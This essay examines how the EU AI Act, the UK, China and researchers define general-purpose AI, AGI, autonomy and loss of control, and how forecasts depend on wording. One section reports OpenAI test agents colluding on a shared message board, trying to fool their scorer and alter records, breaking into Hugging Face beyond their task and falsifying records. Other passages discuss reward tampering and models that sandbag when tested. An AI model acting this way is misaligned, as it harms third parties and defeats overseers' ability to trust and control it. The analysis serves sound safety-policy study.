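The threshold was set by negotiation as well as science. The Council's draft of November 2023 had put it at 10^26, the figure a US executive order had used a month earlier, and the final Act lowered it to 10^25. The draft would also have automatically placed any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU in the tier. In the final Act, that is only one of the factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to place a model in the tier.

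Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the full list of these factors, which include the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. The factor on capabilities includes autonomy, along with adaptability, scalability and access to tools. The Commission says that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". It could therefore put a small model trained with a tenth of the threshold's computation in the stricter tier if customers let it run their accounts for days at a time, even though a larger model that only answers questions might be more capable.

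So EU law does not use autonomy to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but autonomy can contribute to a model being classified as one with systemic risk. The Commission also notes that the Act has no separate category for AI agents and that the term has no legal definition. The ordinary rules for models and systems apply to agents.

### Autonomy and control in the EU's code of practice

The Act's preamble goes further than its definitions in describing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists a model's level of autonomy among the conditions that influence this risk. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not impose duties.

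In July 2025, a voluntary code added more detail. Providers can use it to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

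The code separates what a model can do, what it tends to do and what people let it do. The abilities include operating autonomously, planning far ahead, evading oversight and automating AI research. The tendencies include "goal-pursuing", harmfully resisting changes to its goals, and seeking power. The third category covers circumstances such as the level of human oversight and which tools the model can use.

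The code requires a provider to consider a model that can work alone and tends to resist correction, even if its customers give it little autonomy. The "Levels of AGI" scale leaves out this case. If a model copies its own weights (its parameters) out of secure storage, the provider must normally report this within five days of learning that the model was involved.

Because a model's score depends on the software around it, the code also requires evaluators to use software and tools at least as effective as those that relevant criminals would have, and to test the model in the way customers are expected to use it. They must also guard against a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

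However, the code leaves each provider to write its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Two providers could find the same tendency to resist shutdown in their models, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own.

### Britain's "frontier AI"

Britain chose "frontier AI" as the subject of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The British government defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, this definition compares models with other models.

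In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had defined "frontier AI" differently in *Frontier AI Regulation*, as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Applying that definition requires officials to judge what a model could do to the public, while the British one only requires them to know which models are the best. This made the British definition easier to use when deciding which companies to invite to a summit, but it left out the danger that was the reason for worrying about their models.

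The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published before the summit, listed the risks as misuse, loss of control and harm to society. The government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies but did not require them to. The summit's Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, also imposed no duties. It named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as risks, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It also covered narrow systems that could cause comparable harm, since a program can design toxins without having general abilities.

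Both the United States and China signed the declaration. The vaguer term "frontier AI" probably helped, since the two countries would have struggled to agree in two days on whether AGI requires autonomy. The EU's negotiators seem to have drawn on the declaration, because Recital 110 of the AI Act repeats its wording on misuse and control almost exactly and attributes the concern to "international approaches". LawAI associates the two terms with separate policies, "frontier AI" with the summit and "general-purpose AI" with the Act, but the policies overlap on this point. Only a later British bill, which has not become law, would make superintelligence the legal category.

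### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

The 2025 edition describes AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. It defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Only the definition of an agent includes autonomy.

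Both editions define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2025 edition distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. It reported wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was, but a consensus that existing systems were not capable of it. The 2026 edition still judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but found that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that models more often distinguished tests from real use, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety.

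These definitions differ slightly from the EU code's. Under the code, a model that its developer cannot shut down for one afternoon might count as a loss of control, even if engineers have a clear plan to regain control that evening. The code may not cover passive loss of control, in which people never overrule a system, because they still have the ability to do so. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, complains that the phrase now appears in laws, codes and company policies without a shared meaning that officials can act on. "Loss of control" describes a more relevant concern for regulators than "AGI" does, but they still have to argue over its definition.

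### One Chinese phrase with two translations

In April 2023 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders of China's Communist Party, met to discuss the economy. The official readout called for paying attention to the development of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), creating conditions that encourage innovation, and guarding against risks.

In 通用人工智能, the last four characters mean "artificial intelligence" and the first two mean "general", often in the sense of having many uses. Chinese writers commonly use this phrase for both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI", including when they translate the EU's category, although the two terms are easy to tell apart in English. A research institute in Beijing that openly pursues human-like intelligence also has the phrase in its name. Its English name, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence,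 uses a third translation.

The readout supports either reading, but the choice of term affects what a foreign reader concludes. "China's leaders want to develop AGI" would sound like entry into a race to build a machine that can replace people, while "China's leaders want to develop general-purpose AI" would sound like a response to ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

Later Chinese plans don't settle whether 通用人工智能 means "general-purpose AI" or AGI. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. They covered computing power, data and large language models, which fits "general-purpose AI". But they also encouraged research on brain-inspired systems and robots as new routes to the goal, which sounds much more like AGI. The national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrated on adoption. It aimed for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by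 2027, a target China could meet with existing products.

In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University examined Chinese scientific papers and concluded that the research supports China's public claims to be pursuing AGI. By contrast, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge finds little evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the Chinese government is racing the United States to AGI or superintelligence. He warns that Americans who assume such a race may help to start one.

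The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because scientists can pursue AGI while their government mostly wants better factories. Some Chinese companies certainly pursue it, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his does, using the English abbreviation. But a company's ambition is weak evidence of what the Politburo meant, and a translator who writes "AGI" without a note makes a claim about Chinese strategy that the Chinese phrase cannot support. The same care would help in talks such as those the United States and China held on AI in late 2026.

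### Is compute a good substitute for a definition?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has practical advantages over a definition of AGI. Developers can often tell before training ends that a model will pass it, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has done so or will. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, so the requirement doesn't affect most universities and small firms. A count of operations is also harder to game than a benchmark, because deliberately doing badly on a test doesn't change how much computation was used in training.

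The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's ability and says that officials should adjust the threshold and add benchmarks. The count includes computation used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data, so a developer can't stay below the threshold simply by moving work out of the main training run.

The threshold has proved difficult to adjust. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission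 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July.

This delay resembles the export controls of the 1990s, when officials repeatedly had to raise a limit on computer speed. The EU's problem is harder because there are good reasons both to raise its threshold and to lower it. The threshold should rise as developers use more computation if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, but it may need to fall if the aim is to catch dangerous ones. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold, and would still carry any danger that came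 with that ability.

The training computation threshold also doesn't reflect how people use a model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the supporting software, although its training computation was the same each time. Two companies could likewise give the same model very different permissions, and it would still fall on the same side of the threshold.

These are strong objections to relying on compute alone, but weaker ones to using it as a first filter. Somebody has to choose which of many thousands of models get weeks of expert testing, and a number that developers know in advance is a sensible start. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is supposed to catch the exceptions, so delaying work on the criteria for systemic risk seems a mistake. A higher threshold would be much safer if officials were ready to designate a small model that people had made unusually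 autonomous.

The category at least works as law, because the Commission can enforce these rules without first establishing that a company has built AGI. It gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Three weeks later its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

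For the same reason, when OpenAI's president said in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the claim triggered no new duty in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out the more serious limit that the Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market. Providers must assess the risks during development, but until release the Commission must rely largely on what they tell it.

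## How autonomy became central to the risk argument, 2023 to 2026

The EU's AI Act lets officials consider a model's autonomy when they decide whether it presents systemic risk, but the main trigger is still compute. Some researchers give autonomy a much larger role. Early worries about chatbots were mostly that their answers could be false, offensive or useful to a criminal. A person still had to read the answer and act on it, whereas an AI agent can send emails, move money or run code itself.

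### What makes a system more agentic

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, tried to describe this difference before most people had used an AI agent. They did not draw a line between agents and other software. Instead, they listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
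- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its designers built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The researcher saves a lot of work but no longer decides which papers are relevant, and may never find out what the system left out.

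Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator. But they make only the movements that engineers planned and affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues don't consider them agents. The researchers were worried about systems that work unsupervised and also choose their own methods. None of the four characteristics of agency requires a system to choose its own goal, and underspecification assumes that a person has supplied one.

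Chan and colleagues wrote the paper for researchers who study fairness and accountability, and it is not about AGI. The harms it predicts include delayed effects across whole societies and more power for the few who control the systems. Some of those researchers object to calling software an agent because the term could help companies avoid blame. Chan and colleagues reply that a developer can be responsible for what its agent does, just as a court can hold an employer liable for negligently hiring an employee who causes harm.

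Omohundro had warned about artificial agents in 2008, using the example of a chess robot. But in 2023 Chan and colleagues could still write that the public did not yet widely use agents able to make long-term decisions in open-ended settings. By 2025 the leading AI companies were working hard to build such agents.

### Aguirre's reading of the three letters

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put more emphasis on autonomy in 2025 than he had in 2023. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) wanted to stop companies from building "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning systems at least as good as people at nearly all tasks. That description covers generality and performance but not autonomy, and his main remedy was a hard limit on computation. In 2025 he expanded the essay into *Keep the Future Human*, where he argues that the most acute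 risks come from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, three properties whose initials spell AGI.

Aguirre is not entirely consistent about whether AGI must be autonomous. In one passage of his 2025 essay, he defines full AGI as the ability to do essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts, without mentioning autonomy. In other passages, he adds that AGI would do this autonomously and without needing help or oversight. His definition doesn't require a system to form its own goals, though he thinks AI systems can develop goals nobody gave them and calls the opposite view "absolute nonsense".

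Aguirre uses the three properties mainly to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. Normally, a victim has to show that the developer was at fault. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems with all three properties, so the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Courts already apply this rule to explosives and wild animals. Under his proposal, executives could also face criminal charges in some cases, and a judge could order a company to stop dangerous work before anyone was hurt.

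| System | Property it lacks | Developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing rules for cars, with nothing added |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Lower, based on fault |
| Very capable general system that only answers questions | Autonomy | Lower, based on fault |
| Full AGI | None | Strict, and in some cases criminal |

A company with a very capable general model could therefore reduce its legal risk by making the model less autonomous. It could also keep the model highly capable, general and autonomous if it guaranteed that people could control it. Aguirre wants such a guarantee to include a probability of failure and a justification for that number, as in aviation. As a backstop, he would cap the computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold.

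### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, wants developers to separate intelligence from agency when they design a system, so that the law has less to restrict. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define agency as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals". They argue that developers have pursued agency together with intelligence because people have both, and that many of the benefits of AI don't require agency.

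The concern about AI agents is that nobody knows how to set their goals reliably. A developer may specify a goal badly, so that the agent satisfies the wording but not the intention. Even with a well-specified goal, the agent may learn a different one that happens to produce the same behaviour in training. For example, a robot trained to clean rooms without rugs might learn only to leave no visible dirt, and then sweep dirt under a rug when it encounters one. In a more extreme case, called reward tampering, the agent takes control of whatever measures its success and gives itself the highest score. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting the score.

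The proposed alternative, "Scientist AI", has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If a doctor asked whether a drug caused a patient's rash, the system might weigh the evidence for the drug, an allergy and an infection, and answer that there is a 70% chance the drug was the cause. It would not try to please the doctor or change the treatment.

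Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help human researchers, study how to build smarter systems safely, and act as a guardrail on agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

The limit would have to be very strict. Suppose it allows a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per action, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each carrying exactly that risk. The chance of serious harm would be about 1% a day and 63% over 100 days, if the risks are independent. A company running a thousand such agents would reach 63% in under three hours.

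Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. If it announced a 90% chance that a bank would fail by Friday, customers might withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make such forecasts. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem in which an algorithm that predicts people's interests does better by changing them. Bengio and colleagues propose asking Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. This removes the incentive but makes the answers less useful, because the bank's managers need to know what will happen if customers read the forecast.

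In their research plan, Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution that a larger system would come closer to reaching. If they are right, this would be a big advantage over agents, which they think become more dangerous as they become more capable. But a real system trained on limited data may not get close enough to that solution.

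### The argument for restricting autonomy

Aguirre and Bengio have much the same argument:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe on its own only if it is capable enough to do great harm and free enough to act before people stop it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable agent will pursue what people intended.
3. Capable systems that don't act on their own could provide most of the benefits of AI.
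4. Therefore, policy should restrict the combination of high capability and autonomy, and favour systems that have one without the other.

Aguirre wants the conclusion written into law. Bengio and colleagues mainly want governments and companies to invest in the alternative, and they also appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should be especially careful when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown.

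Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, would object to calling this an argument about AGI, because he thinks AGI need not involve agency. He thinks people associate AGI with agency because of the cultural influence of reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems by rewarding their actions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the policy institute RAND, also emphasises "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit" in its definition of AGI.

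This objection affects how to write a law more than whether to have one. The four steps above don't use the term AGI, so someone could accept them all and still use Lambert's definition. But a ban on "AGI" would cover a brilliant question-answering system under Lambert's definition and not under Aguirre's. A legislator who agrees with Aguirre should therefore name the three properties in the law.

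A more serious objection is that anyone with access to a capable model can easily turn it into an agent by writing a simple loop that keeps prompting it. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make a model less useful, so a company that did this would be at a disadvantage if its rivals did neither.

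Scientist AI may have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues want to use its predictions to design experiments, for example by asking which experiment would reveal the most. A user could just as easily ask which of ten actions would be most likely to bankrupt a competitor, carry out that action and ask again. The system would have no goal of its own, but the user and the system together would pursue one effectively. Safeguards against hidden agency in the model would not prevent this, so somebody would also have to control access to the system and refuse dangerous questions.

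The argument still has some force despite this objection. An accident is less likely if autonomy takes deliberate effort to add, and a law can punish somebody who adds it. But a regulator can't treat a model as permanently passive just because the developer sells it as a chatbot, especially once the developer has published its weights.

Other critics point out that AI without autonomy can still help people do terrible things, for example by explaining how to make a pathogen. Aguirre accepts this, but thinks improved versions of current methods may be enough to stop models from helping criminals, provided that developers control access and don't release powerful models for anyone to modify. He also suggests that an expert virology system should face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive. This exception is sensible, but it means his three properties don't identify every dangerous system.

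Aguirre's restrictions on access would further concentrate power if only a few companies may hold the best models, and an obedient system is ideal for someone who wants to control other people. He proposes publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose data trains the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users, though he admits that powerful interests would resist. These measures would distribute money and access more widely, but none of them would stop a government from using obedient AI to watch its own citizens. The argument for restricting autonomy is therefore strongest as a response to loss of control, and other dangers, such as surveillance, need separate laws.

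The third step is also uncertain. Aguirre argues that biologists with good tools can make great progress without an artificial biologist, but concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is acceptable because people can always build AGI later but may be unable to undo it. Someone with an incurable illness might reasonably disagree.

### METR's time horizon

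To restrict capable autonomous systems, a regulator would need to know how much a system can do without help. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measure works.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. Such a curve can be written as:

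P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour, and a company that needs reliable work should care more about that figure.

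An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a human. METR explicitly rejects the common assumption that an agent with a four-hour horizon can work alone for four hours, and agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

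Horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. But the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

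METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year. If the trend continued, it would rise from 40 hours to 400, or ten working weeks, by late 2027.

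Statisticians have found more problems with the individual figures than with the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current rate of growth, models gain a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so the error would shift a government's estimate of when models reach a given horizon by only that long.

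The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

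The measure's largest gap is work that depends on judgement. Most of the original tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

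Results from ordinary workplaces support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived them from a different capability index, so the exact ratios should be read with caution. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week.

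Even more important for the argument about autonomy, the time horizon measures an agent's performance on long tasks, not its freedom to act. "Levels of AGI" grades that freedom on a separate scale. The time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent will stay within its instructions when it can't complete a task.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days to investigate the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research and METR both published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

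The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Each had to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret code, and an automated scorer would judge the result. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks.

One agent with an impossible task set up a message board in a shared internal software store. About 1,200 agents found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without using the intended weaknesses. But they wrongly believed the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records.

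About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Stealing answers mattered less to them because they could already produce the codes. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their written reasoning showed that they knew it was unethical and outside the scope of their task.

The agents clearly acted without approval and pursued a goal, but it is harder to settle whether they had self-directed goals. OpenAI had assigned the test, and most of what the agents did was meant to get a passing score. In that respect they resembled Omohundro's chess robot. Nobody at OpenAI intended them to break into another company, so they formed that goal themselves, but they did so to pass the assigned test.

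OpenAI had assigned the agents to exploit a weakness, but they instead tried to make the scorer record that they had done so. This resembles the reward tampering that Bengio and colleagues had warned about, although the agents were trying to change a test score rather than a reward.

Some behaviour doesn't fit this explanation well. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would help other agents. Many of them had little to lose, because they had almost run out of time or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But Redwood Research also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which was not part of any agent's task. This is modest evidence of a self-directed goal. The investigation provides much stronger evidence that agents will pursue an assigned goal in ways the people who set it would never have allowed.

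The evidence has limits. The investigators studied about 1,300 records, almost all from one week, and inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. According to Greenblatt's (2026) shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agents had also falsified parts of more than 7% of those records, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators wrote that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions.

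The incident supports the worry about combining capability with autonomy, but it also shows a difficulty for policies that restrict autonomy. OpenAI had not permitted these agents to talk to each other or to attack anyone, and they did so by getting around their restrictions. Under Aguirre's scheme, a company might have claimed lower liability because it kept its agents isolated, so a court would need to ask for proof that the isolation worked. A guardrail that checked each action might have blocked the attack itself. It would have been less effective against the message board, because most individual messages looked harmless and the danger came from hundreds of agents working together.

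A law against systems that set their own goals might not have covered the attack, because OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to pass the test it had given them. A rule against acting outside an authorised scope would be much easier to apply. The European Commission's power to evaluate models would have come too late, because it begins when a model reaches the market and an unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%.

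Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one people get. OpenAI responded by building a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

That is a large improvement on one test, which OpenAI designed with this incident in mind, but it doesn't show what caused the original behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations that would try to trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether OpenAI's agents now respect limits in general or only in situations like this one.

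## Evidence that the definition changes forecasts and policy choices, 2023 to 2026

A ban on AGI would cover different systems under Lambert's definition than under Aguirre's. It is harder to find out whether a definition also changes what people expect and what they want governments to do. The best evidence is about forecasts. Exercises with policymakers provide some evidence, and there is much less about the public or real legislation.

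### Every task and every occupation

In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines meet the same standard in every occupation. For both, Grace's team told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

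High-level machine intelligence and full automation are very nearly the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in a bookkeeper's job, such as checking invoices, chasing late payments and explaining the accounts to the owner. The same goes for every other occupation, so full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

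The researchers' answers put it 69 years later. In their 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues give the median dates for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues also published dates for a 10% chance.

| What machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Disagreement about chips or algorithms would not explain why the larger set of abilities is forecast to arrive first. The gap is also much bigger than the 13 years by which the date for "every task" moved between the two surveys, which were a year apart and fell on either side of ChatGPT's release.

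Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what accounted for the gap, and that it would seem to be a framing effect if the two descriptions refer to the same event. The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents to the occupation questions considered several particular occupations before all occupations, which may have made them think of hard cases. Only the task questions included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. So the survey is strong evidence that the way of asking matters, but it doesn't show how much of the 69-year gap comes from the word "occupation".

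Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were told to think about feasibility, which should have excluded deployment, though some may have considered it anyway. In a later chapter, the review also defines high-level machine intelligence by Müller and Bostrom's older and much easier standard, which covers only most professions. Busy legislators can confuse the two definitions just as these specialists did in a report about definitions.

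Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A minister who hears that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" would therefore need to know exactly what the experts were asked before using the date.

The dates are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI researchers had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. 2116 therefore looks less believable than it did in 2023, but the 69-year gap is still evidence that wording affects forecasts, whether or not either date is right.

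The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a newer survey of a panel including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. One question was when a scenario of "rapid AI progress" would arrive. This scenario is a third way of describing very advanced AI, so the answers are not a simple update of the 2047 or 2116 forecasts.

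In reporting earlier results from the same panel, the institute initially mistook a predicted share of votes for a probability. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticised this interpretation. A panellist who answered 23% might be certain that the other 77% would choose something slower, and so think rapid progress very unlikely to be the panel's main answer. The institute corrected its report.

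### Two questions on Metaculus

While Grace and colleagues described one event in two ways, the forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about "general AI" that describe different events. In January 2020 a user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a system that could do several things a typical college-educated person would find easy. *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets a stricter standard. Both require a single system to meet every criterion.

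| Requirement | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, and a test of ambiguous pronouns | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
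| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems |
| Practical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

In late October 2025, forecasters expected the weak system in October 2027 and the stricter one in June 2033. By mid-2026, according to Metaculus, the dates were September 3, 2027 and November 8, 2030, so the gap had shrunk from more than five and a half years to a little over three. By November 2026, the estimate for the stricter question had moved to April 15, 2030. That question was still open, although OpenAI's president had said two months earlier that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

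The two forecasts sensibly differ, because building a model car requires a robot, unlike passing a maths exam. Reporting either date as "when forecasters expect AGI" without giving the rules would be a mistake, because one newspaper could then announce AGI for 2027 and another for 2030 while both quoted the same website correctly.

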